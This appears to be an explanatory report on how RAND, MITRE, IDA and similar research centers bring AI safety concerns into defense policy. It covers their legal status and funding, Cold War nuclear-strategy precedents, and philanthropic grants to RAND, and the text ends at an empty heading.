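# How RAND, MITRE, IDA and other security research centers carry AI safety ideas into government

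## What defense research centers are and how they come to handle AI safety ideas

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including misuse, accidents and loss of human control. It developed largely among computer scientists, philosophers and a few philanthropists, most of whom had little standing in defense ministries or intelligence agencies. Many of their ideas have reached these agencies through research organizations that officials already knew: RAND, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States, and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain. Each can act as an intermediary, restating ideas from one community so that another can use them.

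An AI safety idea usually starts as a concern among AI researchers, for instance that a thief could copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. A research center restates the concern in terms its clients already use, such as a scale of attackers and the defenses that would stop each of them. Officials then encounter it in a threat catalogue, test procedure, strategy paper or crisis game, and may respond with a decision such as a new rule or contract clause. Many ideas never get that far. Those that do can change along the way, especially when a center restates them, because someone has to choose which parts of the concern to keep. The center's influence is also hard to measure, because officials might have reached the same decision without its help.

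### The legal model

RAND, MITRE and IDA all operate federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, an unusual legal status that gives them much of their standing. *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government purchasing, says that an FFRDC meets a special long-term research need that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as effectively. A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm runs the center, either as a free-standing organization or as a distinct unit inside a larger one. The sponsoring agency funds and monitors the center and is responsible for its overall use.

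*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Gallo, 2026), traces the model to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists but struggled to recruit them under its own rules. Many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to contractors, which is still part of the model's appeal. Gallo counted 41 FFRDCs in February 2026, sponsored or co-sponsored by 12 agencies. Federal agencies funded more than $31 billion of research and development at the centers in fiscal year 2024, up from nearly $6 billion in 2001 after adjusting for inflation. Most of the centers do not give policy advice. Twenty-six are laboratories, and the largest, Sandia National Laboratories, spent about $4.6 billion in federal research money in 2024, roughly twenty times the total for RAND's four centers.

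The Federal Acquisition Regulation lets an FFRDC see government and supplier data that ordinary contractors cannot, including sensitive and proprietary data, and draw on an agency's employees and facilities. The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018, amended 2019) commits the department to giving its own centers as much of this access as it practically and lawfully can. An official who wants a study has to specify in advance what classified or proprietary material the work will need and then help the center obtain it.

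The conflict-of-interest rules exist to make that access acceptable. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Avoidance of Conflict of Interest* (2007), a memorandum to the officials who sponsored the department's centers, explains the reasoning most clearly. Sponsors must be able to share military and intelligence information, companies' commercial secrets and the government's own budget plans without hesitation, so even the appearance of a conflict is a problem. The memorandum required each parent organization to keep a written policy, report conflicts as they arose and screen the people who could influence findings, normally through an annual statement of their financial interests. It also recorded that some existing agreements and policies had not met the minimum requirements. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement's *235.017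 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* separately bars the department from funding a center if one of its trustees or directors also sits on the board of a company with a defense contract, unless the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for board members.

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, an FFRDC also may not bid against outside firms when an agency asks for proposals, except to operate an FFRDC. Its agreement with its sponsor lasts at most five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review. The ban on bidding need not extend to the rest of the parent organization, but the Department of Defense limits the parent's outside work. The parent may work for public bodies and nonprofits outside its FFRDC contracts, but unless it is a university, it normally may not work for companies. The outside work may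 not compete with the FFRDC's core work or damage its credibility by creating a real or perceived conflict of interest. These rules matter for AI because they let a nonprofit such as RAND run both a defense research center and a program funded by private donors.

Analysts at a defense FFRDC have limited freedom to pick their subjects. An official proposes a project, justifies giving it to an FFRDC and describes the research design. The primary sponsor, the senior official responsible for the center, must approve every task before it goes on contract. The centers can also do some independent research on future needs. Congress caps the staff years that the Department of Defense can buy from its centers. The department's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* puts the ceiling at 6,053, with 1,148 of those set aside for study and analysis centers. Requests regularly exceed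 the ceiling, so a study of an AI system that does not exist yet has to compete for staff years with more immediate questions about budgets and weapons.

### What worries Congress

Members of Congress have complained about FFRDCs for decades, and Gallo sorted the complaints into five groups: weak oversight, competition with private firms, "mission creep", contracts awarded without competition, and aging buildings. Much of the criticism concerns the nuclear and energy laboratories, such as the hard drives that went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. Aging buildings matter little for centers that mainly produce reports.

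Mission creep is more relevant to AI. It means a center's drift into new fields or toward new clients, which critics see as a departure from the special need that justified the center. An FFRDC that takes up AI risk therefore has to argue that AI now bears on its sponsor's mission. The lack of competition also matters because it protects incumbents. RAND has operated Project Air Force since 1946, and every year since 1993 Congress has barred the Defense Department from establishing new FFRDCs. While that ban stands, a young AI safety organization cannot set up its own defense FFRDC, however good its work.

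Gallo cited mixed findings on oversight from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2019 the auditors found that all five of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the rules. Three years later they found that the office in charge of the department's FFRDC program did not receive yearly information on how well the centers performed. So the department checks for conflicts of interest more reliably than it checks whether the research was useful, and there is little official evidence on whether a particular AI report made a difference.

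### How RAND, MITRE and IDA differ

The three organizations do different jobs, though officials often speak of them together. The spending figures below are sums from Gallo's list of centers for fiscal year 2024 and cover only federally funded research and development at FFRDCs.

| | RAND | MITRE | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDCs | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Federal research spending | about $235 million | about $2.4 billion | about $332 million |
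| Sponsors | Defense Department, including Army and Air Force; Homeland Security | Defense, Homeland Security, Health, Transportation, Treasury, Veterans Affairs, Social Security, and the standards agency NIST | Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; National Science Foundation |
| Main type of work | Policy studies and analysis | Systems engineering and integration | Studies and analysis, plus a computing laboratory |

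RAND is the smallest of the three by this measure and the most concerned with policy. All four of its FFRDCs are study and analysis centers, which advise on strategy and decisions. Its National Defense Research Institute has the widest range of clients. *About NSRD*, RAND's page on the division that operates the institute, lists sponsors including the office of the defense secretary, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy and the intelligence side of the Defense Department.

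MITRE is about ten times larger and does mostly engineering. Four of its six centers help agencies specify, choose and test complex systems, for clients ranging from the Pentagon to the tax and benefits agencies. MITRE engineers who work on AI risk tend to produce things other engineers can apply. The organization's best-known contribution, ATLAS, is a public catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems. IDA's work falls between RAND's and MITRE's. Its main center does studies for the defense secretary's staff and is especially strong in how to test military equipment. A second center does communications and computing research under the National Security Agency, and a small third one works on science policy. These differences largely explain why the same concern about unreliable AI might lead to a strategy paper at RAND and a test method at IDA.

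### RAND's sponsored work and its gift-funded work

Much of RAND's best-known writing on advanced AI comes from outside its FFRDCs. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. On its page for the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND places the center in its Global and Emerging Risks division and describes the research as independently initiated. The money comes from operating income and philanthropic gifts. No agency commissioned the program the way the Army commissions a study from RAND's Arroyo Center.

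RAND openly says that it uses philanthropy for questions that may be too big, too complex or too new for its clients, and AGI fits that description well. Gifts also fall outside the congressional ceiling on staff years. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, but a donor can still decide which subjects get staff and time. RAND acknowledges that its topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests".

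Gifts to RAND nearly tripled in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, from $32.7 million to $96.7 million, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Donors limited when or how RAND could use about three-quarters of the new money, and a single donor accounted for about 68% of the gifts promised to RAND but not yet received. The statements do not name that donor or break the gifts down by subject, so they do not show how much went to AI. The gift total also understates RAND's philanthropic funding, because foundation grants for research are counted under "contracts and grants".

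Government work is still much the larger business. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million in fiscal 2025, and federal agencies supplied 92% of the U.S. portion. *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given the National Defense Research Institute a single $452.5 million order for research, modeling, simulations and wargaming. That is more than six times the federal research money the institute spent in 2024.

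The split between RAND's FFRDC work and its gift-funded work complicates both the praise and the criticism of its AI research. A Pentagon reader sees RAND's name on both commissioned studies and papers from the AGI center, and both go through RAND's quality assurance process. But the procedure by which an official requests a study, justifies it and supplies the data applies only to FFRDC work. A gift-funded paper can reach an official without anyone in government having asked the question. The researchers may have long defense experience and colleagues with security clearances, but their project does not have an FFRDC's privileged access. Critics who say that donors steer a federal research center also overlook this split, since the donors' money pays for work outside the federal contracts.

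### Think tanks without a sponsor

RAND's AGI center is funded more like an ordinary think tank than an FFRDC, and several think tanks also carry AI safety ideas to officials. Washington has the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an independent institute for defense and foreign policy. RUSI, in London, was founded in 1831 and has close ties to the British armed forces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which is far younger and smaller, advises the British government on extreme risks, including AI.

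None of the four is an FFRDC, a status that exists only in American procurement law. They may do paid work for governments, but no agency is responsible for their overall use or approves their whole program. They can publish on subjects no official has asked about and criticize a ministry without risking a sponsoring agreement. But they have no standing right to sensitive data, so they rely on public sources, interviews and the contacts of staff who used to work in government. Their independence from donors depends on their own policies, because the FFRDC rules on conflicts of interest do not apply to them.

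### Securitization, and what people hope and fear from it

When one of these organizations brings an AI worry to a defense ministry, it is likely to present the worry as a matter of national security. Scholars of international relations call this securitization, and it changes who handles an issue and what measures seem acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed the idea in Copenhagen in the 1980s and 1990s. They were interested in how a speaker persuades an audience that a problem is too urgent for ordinary politics. For example, the company and the police deal with the theft of an AI model if it is treated as a commercial crime, but if officials come to see it as a threat to the nation, intelligence agencies take an interest, and secrecy rules or export controls start to look reasonable.

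Supporters of this route hope for access and credibility. Defense and intelligence agencies have money, technical staff and legal powers that AI safety groups lack, and they routinely plan for unlikely disasters. They are also used to taking advice from the established centers. One of the Department of Defense's stated purposes for its FFRDCs is to help new ideas and technology pass into its programs, which is close to the role of an intermediary. Analysts with access to classified material can also test a researcher's fear against what foreign intelligence services are able to do, which outsiders cannot do. The argument is strongest for sponsored work, because gift-funded papers benefit from a center's credibility but do not automatically come with the access.

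The corresponding worry is that the centers may distort AI safety ideas. Defense agencies exist to deal with adversaries, so dangers that involve one, such as theft by a foreign state, are easier to explain to them. Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, would remain a danger even if every rival disappeared. An analyst who wants a hearing has reason to stress the rival, and officials who hear mostly about the rival may conclude that the answer is to build faster and share less, which could leave less time for safety work. The conflict-of-interest rules cover financial and personal interests, but an honest analyst with neither can still share a client's assumptions about what counts as a threat.

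## The Cold War precedent: RAND and nuclear stability

RAND made its name through its work on nuclear weapons. It led much of the early American thinking on nuclear strategy, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). In the 1950s its analysts argued that bombers should be able to survive a surprise attack, that nuclear weapons should carry locks, and that enemies could cooperate to make a surprise attack less tempting. Governments eventually acted on all three ideas, but RAND deserves much more credit for some than for others.

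### Bombers that survive a first strike

The bomber study began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters planners, put a set of questions to RAND. In 1952, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, asked for faster work. As RAND later recounted, the analysts finished the first phase in 1953 and briefed it widely to the Air Staff and Air Force commands. The full version, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), known as R-266, followed in April 1954. It examined where Strategic Air Command should keep its nuclear bombers later in the decade.

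The existing plan relied on about 1,600 B-47s, medium bombers that could fly 1,750 nautical miles to a target and return without refueling. That range was too short for a round trip from the United States to the Soviet Union. Most of the bombers would sit on 30 American bases in peacetime. Once war began, nearly all combat-ready medium-bomber units would move to about 70 overseas bases and fight from there.

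Wohlstetter and colleagues compared four ways of operating bombers: from bases near the Soviet Union, from overseas bases farther back, from the United States with refueling in the air, and from the United States with short refueling stops on the ground overseas. They considered the effects of several distances, including those to targets, to American supplies, and from Soviet airfields. The last weighed heavily against the existing plan, because Soviet bombers could easily reach bases that were close to Soviet targets.

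They estimated that a single mass attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on their American bases if the crews had too little warning. With adequate warning, the crews could fly the planes away and losses would fall below 20 percent. Crews overseas would rarely have time to escape, because five-sixths of the planned bases lay within 100 miles of the sea and submarines could launch short-range attacks. In their comparison, moving the bases partway back was the worst option of all, because it lengthened the flights and still left the planes exposed to atomic attack.

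Refueling in the air kept the bombers safer but was too expensive, since an air-refueled campaign against a set of Soviet industrial targets cost more than three times as much as one with ground stops. The team therefore recommended basing the bombers at home and landing them at overseas bases near enemy territory only to refuel, for two or three hours. The team also wanted radar warnings to trigger evacuation automatically, and the evacuation plan kept separate from the attack plan so that saving the force came first.

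The RAND analysts' reasoning about uncertainty has held up better than their details about aircraft. Spreading bombers over more bases stops working if the enemy builds more bombs, and shelters stop working if the bombs get bigger. Having the bombers elsewhere when the attack comes works about equally well in either case. The analysts did not know how many bombs the Soviet Union would have in 1956, so they favored the defense that depended least on that number.

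It is harder to say how much of this the Air Force did because of RAND. RAND's April 1954 report already referred to the old plan as "formerly programmed". The Air Force had by then adopted refueling bases for some medium-bomber units, and the report attributed the revision of the plan to the growing Soviet stockpile. RAND's briefings in 1953 may have contributed, but the report does not say they did. The Air Force also continued to use forward bases, keeping medium bombers on alert in England, Morocco and Spain from 1957 to 1965.

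The general idea spread more widely than the advice about bases. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, warned that the defenses planned for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter then disputed the common belief that two sides with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. He argued that deterrence depends on the force that would be left to strike back after an attack, and that a government has to keep working to preserve that force. According to the introduction to a magazine version of the article, Wohlstetter had recently advised the American delegation at the Geneva conference on surprise attack.

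### Locks on nuclear weapons

When nuclear weapons stand ready at all times, someone might fire one without an order or set one off by accident. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a RAND memorandum (Iklé, 1958), proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from arming until it has gone through the conditions of a real mission, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

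Engineers at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories were also working on the problem, and developed a coded switch for the arming circuits. Members of Congress took an interest after an inspection of NATO bases, where sometimes the only American control over a bomb on an allied aircraft was one young sentry with a rifle. The sentry at a German airfield reportedly said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without permission. Sandia showed Congress a prototype of the switch in the spring of 1961.

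On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered "permissive links", as officials called the locks, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. His order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), included a memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who had reviewed the equipment with the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department.

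Wiesner listed four things a lock might do: stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon, satisfy the legal and political requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a stolen weapon useless. Existing safeguards already gave some protection against mentally ill individuals, and a stolen weapon would be useless only if it destroyed itself when someone tampered with it. Wiesner thought the available equipment would protect well against mentally ill individuals and deter unauthorized use by troops.

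He also priced five programs. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft. The largest, at $23.4 million, covered everything assigned to NATO, including weapons on some aircraft carriers, and would be finished in August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest. Commanders had long worried that a lock might leave them with a useless weapon in wartime. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the American custodian beside the weapon held it, the troops would be as ready as before. Kennedy could therefore order the locks before deciding who would hold the codes.

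Neither Kennedy's order nor Wiesner's memo mentions RAND. Iklé had proposed locks more than three years earlier, and his memorandum probably helped make the idea respectable, but the laboratories supplied the device, and much of the urgency came from worries about allied custody. Installation was slow. In 1974 the defense secretary learned that many short-range weapons still had no such locks, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks, which Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap for some weapons.

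### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist trained in modeling national economies, brought a different kind of argument to RAND. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational governments could start a war that neither wanted. Each side might slightly fear an attack, and might also fear that the other would strike first because it was afraid too. Schelling wanted to know whether, in an explicit model, these fears could reinforce each other without anyone being foolish or malicious.

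A small game shows the problem, using illustrative numbers that are not Schelling's. Each government either waits or strikes. The first number in each pair is the result for the United States and the second is for the Soviet Union. Zero means peace.

| | Vulnerable forces | Survivable forces |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| United States strikes, Soviet Union waits | −20, −100 | −90, −100 |
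| United States waits, Soviet Union strikes | −100, −20 | −100, −90 |
| Both strike | −70, −70 | −95, −95 |

In the column for vulnerable forces, the side that strikes first destroys most of the other's weapons and faces only weak retaliation. Peace is still the best result for both. But if a government assigns probability *p* to an attack by the other side, waiting has an expected value of −100*p*, and striking has one of −20(1 − *p*) − 70*p*, or −20 − 50*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, so a government that puts the chance of attack above 40 percent does better to strike.

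Now suppose that American leaders see only a 10 percent chance of attack. Waiting is worth −10 to them and striking −25, so they wait. Then a false alarm persuades Soviet leaders that the chance of an American attack is 50 percent. For them, waiting is worth −50 and striking −45, so they prepare to strike. If American leaders find out what Soviet leaders believe, they can no longer reasonably hold to their 10 percent estimate. They now expect an attack, which makes striking, at −70, better than waiting, at −100. Both governments go to war because Soviet leaders were mistaken about American intentions.

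Survivable forces break this chain because the victim of a first strike can still do terrible damage in return. In the right-hand column, attacking is therefore worth −90 even against an opponent that waits. The frightened Soviet leaders still see a 50 percent chance of attack, but they wait because waiting is now worth −50 and striking −92.5. American leaders then have no reason to revise their estimate. A government would have to be about 95 percent sure of an attack before striking made sense.

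The game also implies, oddly, that the United States is safer when Soviet missiles are hard to destroy. A Soviet government that is confident it could retaliate after an attack has less reason to shoot first in a crisis. This gave the two enemies something to cooperate on even as they prepared to fight each other.

The argument also implied that reducing the number of missiles could make both sides less safe, as Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose each side has the same number of missiles, and each missile can be aimed at one enemy missile and destroys it 80 percent of the time. With 10 missiles each, the victim of a first strike can expect to keep 2. With 200 each, it can expect to keep 40. If it takes 20 missiles to retaliate convincingly, a treaty that allows 200 is safer than one that allows 10.

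In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) described a recent and widespread change in thinking about arms control, which he attributed largely to concern about surprise attack. Measures against surprise attack could be part of a national military policy and did not require anyone to renounce one. Schelling thought they might therefore win even the support of the armed services, whose officers would not listen to calls for disarmament. He had moved the subject from whether to have weapons to how to arrange them, which military planners already considered their responsibility.

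Schelling and Morton Halperin developed the program in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence if it came, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. It could include tacit restraint as well as treaties, and it did not have to reduce the number of weapons. Halperin later worked in the Pentagon on missile defense and arms control.

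By then missile defense had become the main test of the theory. Defenses work best against a small, disorganized attack, which is all a country could mount after losing most of its missiles. A government with good defenses might therefore hope to strike first and intercept the retaliation. In the game above, the value of a first strike would rise from −90 back toward −20. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited such defenses on both sides, so each country agreed to leave itself largely open to retaliation.

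### Adler and Kuklick on who influenced whom

Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders could not learn from experience how one might start or how to prevent it. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that American strategists relied on theories and models instead. They formed what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and about what governments should do. Adler described the spread of their ideas as a kind of evolution, in which experts produced new ideas, politicians selected some, and these passed to Soviet experts and officials and finally into the ABM Treaty.

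Adler described the community of strategists as a collection of factions with enough in common to stand together against rivals. This makes the theory more realistic but also harder to test, since almost any policy that was later adopted will have had a supporter somewhere in a loose enough community.

Bruce Kuklick, a historian of American ideas, was much less impressed. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he examined strategists and foreign policy thinkers from George Kennan to Henry Kissinger and concluded that many brilliant ones had little effect. At best, in his view, they gave officials justifications for policies already adopted on political grounds. The exceptions, such as Kissinger, understood how power worked and held some of it themselves. In a review, Heineman called the book unsettling for anyone who believes that academic thought is important to policymaking.

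The bomber study gives Kuklick some support, because the Air Force was already changing its plans and had its own reasons to want a force that could survive. The locks do too, because Kennedy would have had a political problem with nuclear weapons in allied hands even without Iklé. Adler's case is stronger for the ABM Treaty. Without some theory of stability, it is hard to see why a government would regard defending its own cities as dangerous. When Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, argued in 1967 that such defenses were dangerous, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty five years later.

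A plainer explanation also fits that sequence. Missile defenses were expensive and did not work very well, and each government had reason to fear that the other would build better ones. Leaders might have wanted a limit for those reasons and found the strategists' language convenient. Even then, the experts would have affected what the two governments agreed to limit, though perhaps not whether they wanted an agreement. Kuklick's argument is mainly about whether they wanted one, so the two authors disagree less than it first appears.

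### Counterforce and Vietnam

Counterforce, the strategy of aiming at an enemy's military forces and sparing its cities, is the clearest case of a RAND idea reaching policy, but it worked against stability. McNamara filled his office with analysts from places like RAND, whom Kent's memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, calls the "Whiz Kids." Two of them, Charles Hitch and Alain Enthoven, arranged for their former colleague William Kaufmann to brief McNamara on counterforce. The idea was new to McNamara, according to an account published by Weapons and Warfare. He had just returned from Strategic Air Command, appalled to learn that the war plan would wipe out even Albania.

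The new war plan of 1962 incorporated counterforce. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it aimed only 18 percent of the weapons at cities and industry. An analyst had reached the defense secretary through former colleagues and briefed him, and the plan changed within about two years. Neither the bomber study nor Iklé's memorandum can be linked as directly to a change in policy.

Counterforce was meant to be humane, offering a way to fight without killing whole populations. But weapons that can destroy an enemy's missiles also give that enemy a reason to fear a first strike, and in Schelling's game this pushes both sides back toward the column for vulnerable forces. Counterforce also sets no obvious limit on the size of an arsenal, because every new Soviet missile is another target. McNamara turned against the doctrine partly because the services, especially the Air Force, used it to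 justify bigger budgets. RAND analysts had given the government one argument for making both sides' weapons safe from attack and another for being able to attack them, and either argument could support a larger arsenal.

The link to Vietnam is looser. Herman Kahn, who had made his name at RAND before leaving to help found another institute, published *On Escalation* in 1965, as the bombing of North Vietnam began. Deborah Shapley's *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara, describes the air campaign as following similar principles. Planners would raise the pressure in controlled steps and bargain as they went, a method that seemed to have worked in the Cuban missile crisis. Shapley thought it also appealed to McNamara as a way to control the emotions of war.

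Another RAND strategist, Bernard Brodie, had explained in advance why controlled escalation might fail. He wrote in 1959 that war always involves the emotions and that the "collapse of inhibitions" at its start makes later violence hard to contain. Officials adopted controlled escalation but not Brodie's warning, although both were available in the same body of work.

### How much of the precedent applies to AI

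Some members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, have found Adler's strategists encouraging and similar to their own community. Matthijs Maas made the scholarly case in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), arguing that organized groups of experts can start arms control for military AI, as they did for nuclear weapons, and that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon even when states have reasons to want it. If he is right, neither the lack of a treaty today nor the rivalry between great powers is a sufficient reason to give up. RAND researchers have also returned to game theory, this time to study a race for AGI.

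Maas was more pessimistic about accidents. Complex systems with closely linked parts sometimes fail in ways that nobody planned for, as nuclear forces have. Maas expected many military AI systems to fail this way too, and concluded that promises of "meaningful human control" would be largely inadequate. Having a person make the final decision does not help much if that person cannot understand or correct what the system has done.

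In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz pointed to a more basic difference. AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, which changed almost everything armies did, than like a particular weapon. Private companies also drive much of its development, so military uses could spread quickly and leave the first country to adopt them with only a short lead. But Horowitz also wrote that if commercial AI proves hard to adapt for military use, the advantage could stay with the United States and China, and the competition would look more like the one RAND's strategists knew.

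## Philanthropic money and staff at RAND

RAND's bomber study began with questions from the Air Force, which also paid for it. Much of RAND's research on advanced AI has instead depended on gifts from private donors who worry about the technology. The largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, which was also the largest early funder of AI safety and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It recommended the gifts, and the money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

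### The grants

Between April 2023 and May 2025, Open Philanthropy made six gifts to RAND totaling $32 million under its program on risks from advanced AI.

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China center | Luke Muehlhauser |
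| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund | Luke Muehlhauser |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives | Not listed |
| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Trevor Levin |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training program; research fund; graduate school; China center | Luke Muehlhauser |

Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, and Levin worked on the same team. The July 2024 entry is partly an inference, because Open Philanthropy mentioned support in July when it recorded the August gift but didn't give the amount. The Open Philanthropy grant list includes $5 million for "Emerging Technology Initiatives (2024)", which fits no other date in the sequence.

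Open Philanthropy separately gave RAND $14 million for work on biosecurity, including training for people entering the field. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity program, recommended the gift. The gift brings the known total to $46 million.

Tax filings offer a rough check on these figures. According to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a summary of American tax records, Good Ventures made nine grants to RAND worth $39.3 million in 2023 and 2024. The AI gifts from those two years come to $29.5 million, so the filings probably include much of the biosecurity money. The totals are unlikely to match exactly, because a foundation can pay a large gift in instalments.

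The May 2025 gift is the latest known from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving for RAND's AI work, but other donors have also contributed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, gave about $1 million to the Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

A larger sum came through the Audacious Project, in which donors jointly fund ambitious charitable work. It raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), about $17 million of this was for METR, which would leave up to $21 million for RAND. The partners are developing tests that can reveal dangerous capabilities before a company releases a model. RAND's *Canary* describes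 RAND's contribution as policy research and METR's as expertise in how AI systems behave when they act on their own.

### Gifts at the president's discretion

Open Philanthropy gave this money for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion, and he allocated it to programs within RAND. A foundation's research grant normally goes to a particular project, with an agreed budget and a researcher in charge. The arrangement also differs from RAND's FFRDC work, where the sponsor approves each task.

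According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy explained the first gift by saying it had been impressed by Matheny's work in the intelligence community, at Georgetown and in the White House, and thought RAND was in a good position to use the money. It gave the same reasons a year later, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*.

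The published descriptions already include Matheny's choices about where to spend the money, but not whether he and Open Philanthropy had discussed those choices before the gifts were final. "Discretion" therefore refers only to who had the formal power to decide, not to how much each side knew about the other's plans.

It is also unclear how much of the $32 million went to AI. Open Philanthropy counted all six gifts as AI grants, but at least two of them, worth $13 million in total, also supported RAND's graduate school and its new center for research on China. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, which covers the larger gift, does not break down the sum by use. Neither does Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, which covers the other.

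### What the gifts helped build

The first gift launched the training program and the research fund. The fund was meant to produce information that policymakers need for decisions about emerging technology and security, a purpose broad enough to cover papers on computer chips or the theft of AI models. Later gifts continued to fund both programs and also supported the graduate school and the China center.

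All of the August 2024 gift went to the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The center has since become the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. Longterm Wiki lists Sella Nevo as its founder and says its research areas include AI governance, biosecurity and cybersecurity.

That center is now in RAND's Global and Emerging Risks division, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). The division also includes the China Research Center, the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, a forecasting program, and research on making decisions under deep uncertainty. Most of the programs that Open Philanthropy supported are therefore grouped together within RAND, separate from the divisions that run its federal research centers.

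Other donors helped pay for RAND's expansion in these years. RAND (2024) announced that a fundraising campaign that began in March 2020 had raised $466 million, the most in its history. During the campaign, RAND created the Global and Emerging Risks division and 18 new centers, institutes and endowed or named positions. RAND's graduate school opened a campus in the Washington area and started a master's degree in national security policy.

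Much of the campaign supported work unrelated to AI, including research on housing, veterans, health and education. RAND's selection of notable contributors included the Gates Foundation, Arnold Ventures and the Lowy Family Foundation, but not Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures.

### How the gifts compare with RAND's income

RAND's fiscal year runs from October to September, so four of the six AI gifts, totaling $24 million, fell in fiscal 2024. They equaled about 4.7 percent of RAND's total revenue of $510.7 million that year. In fiscal 2025 the only known AI gift from Open Philanthropy was the one for $2.5 million, less than half a percent of RAND's $555.7 million in revenue.

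In fiscal 2024, the $24 million in gifts equaled nearly three-quarters of the $32.7 million that RAND reported as contributions. The comparison is approximate because RAND may have recorded some of the money in a different year or under contracts and grants.

Contributions then rose by about $64 million in fiscal 2025, even though Open Philanthropy's listed AI gifts fell sharply, so most of the increase must have come from other donors or from gifts missing from the table. Some of it could be RAND's share of the Canary funding, which METR announced in October 2024, early in the fiscal year.

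Comparing the gifts with RAND's spending on AI would be more useful, but RAND's accounts report all research spending as a single figure, $431.6 million in fiscal 2025. If AI research cost $20 million a year, gifts of $10 million a year would pay for half of it but make up only about 2 percent of RAND's revenue. The public accounts do not show whether the true share of AI research paid for by gifts is close to half.

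### The donors RAND discloses

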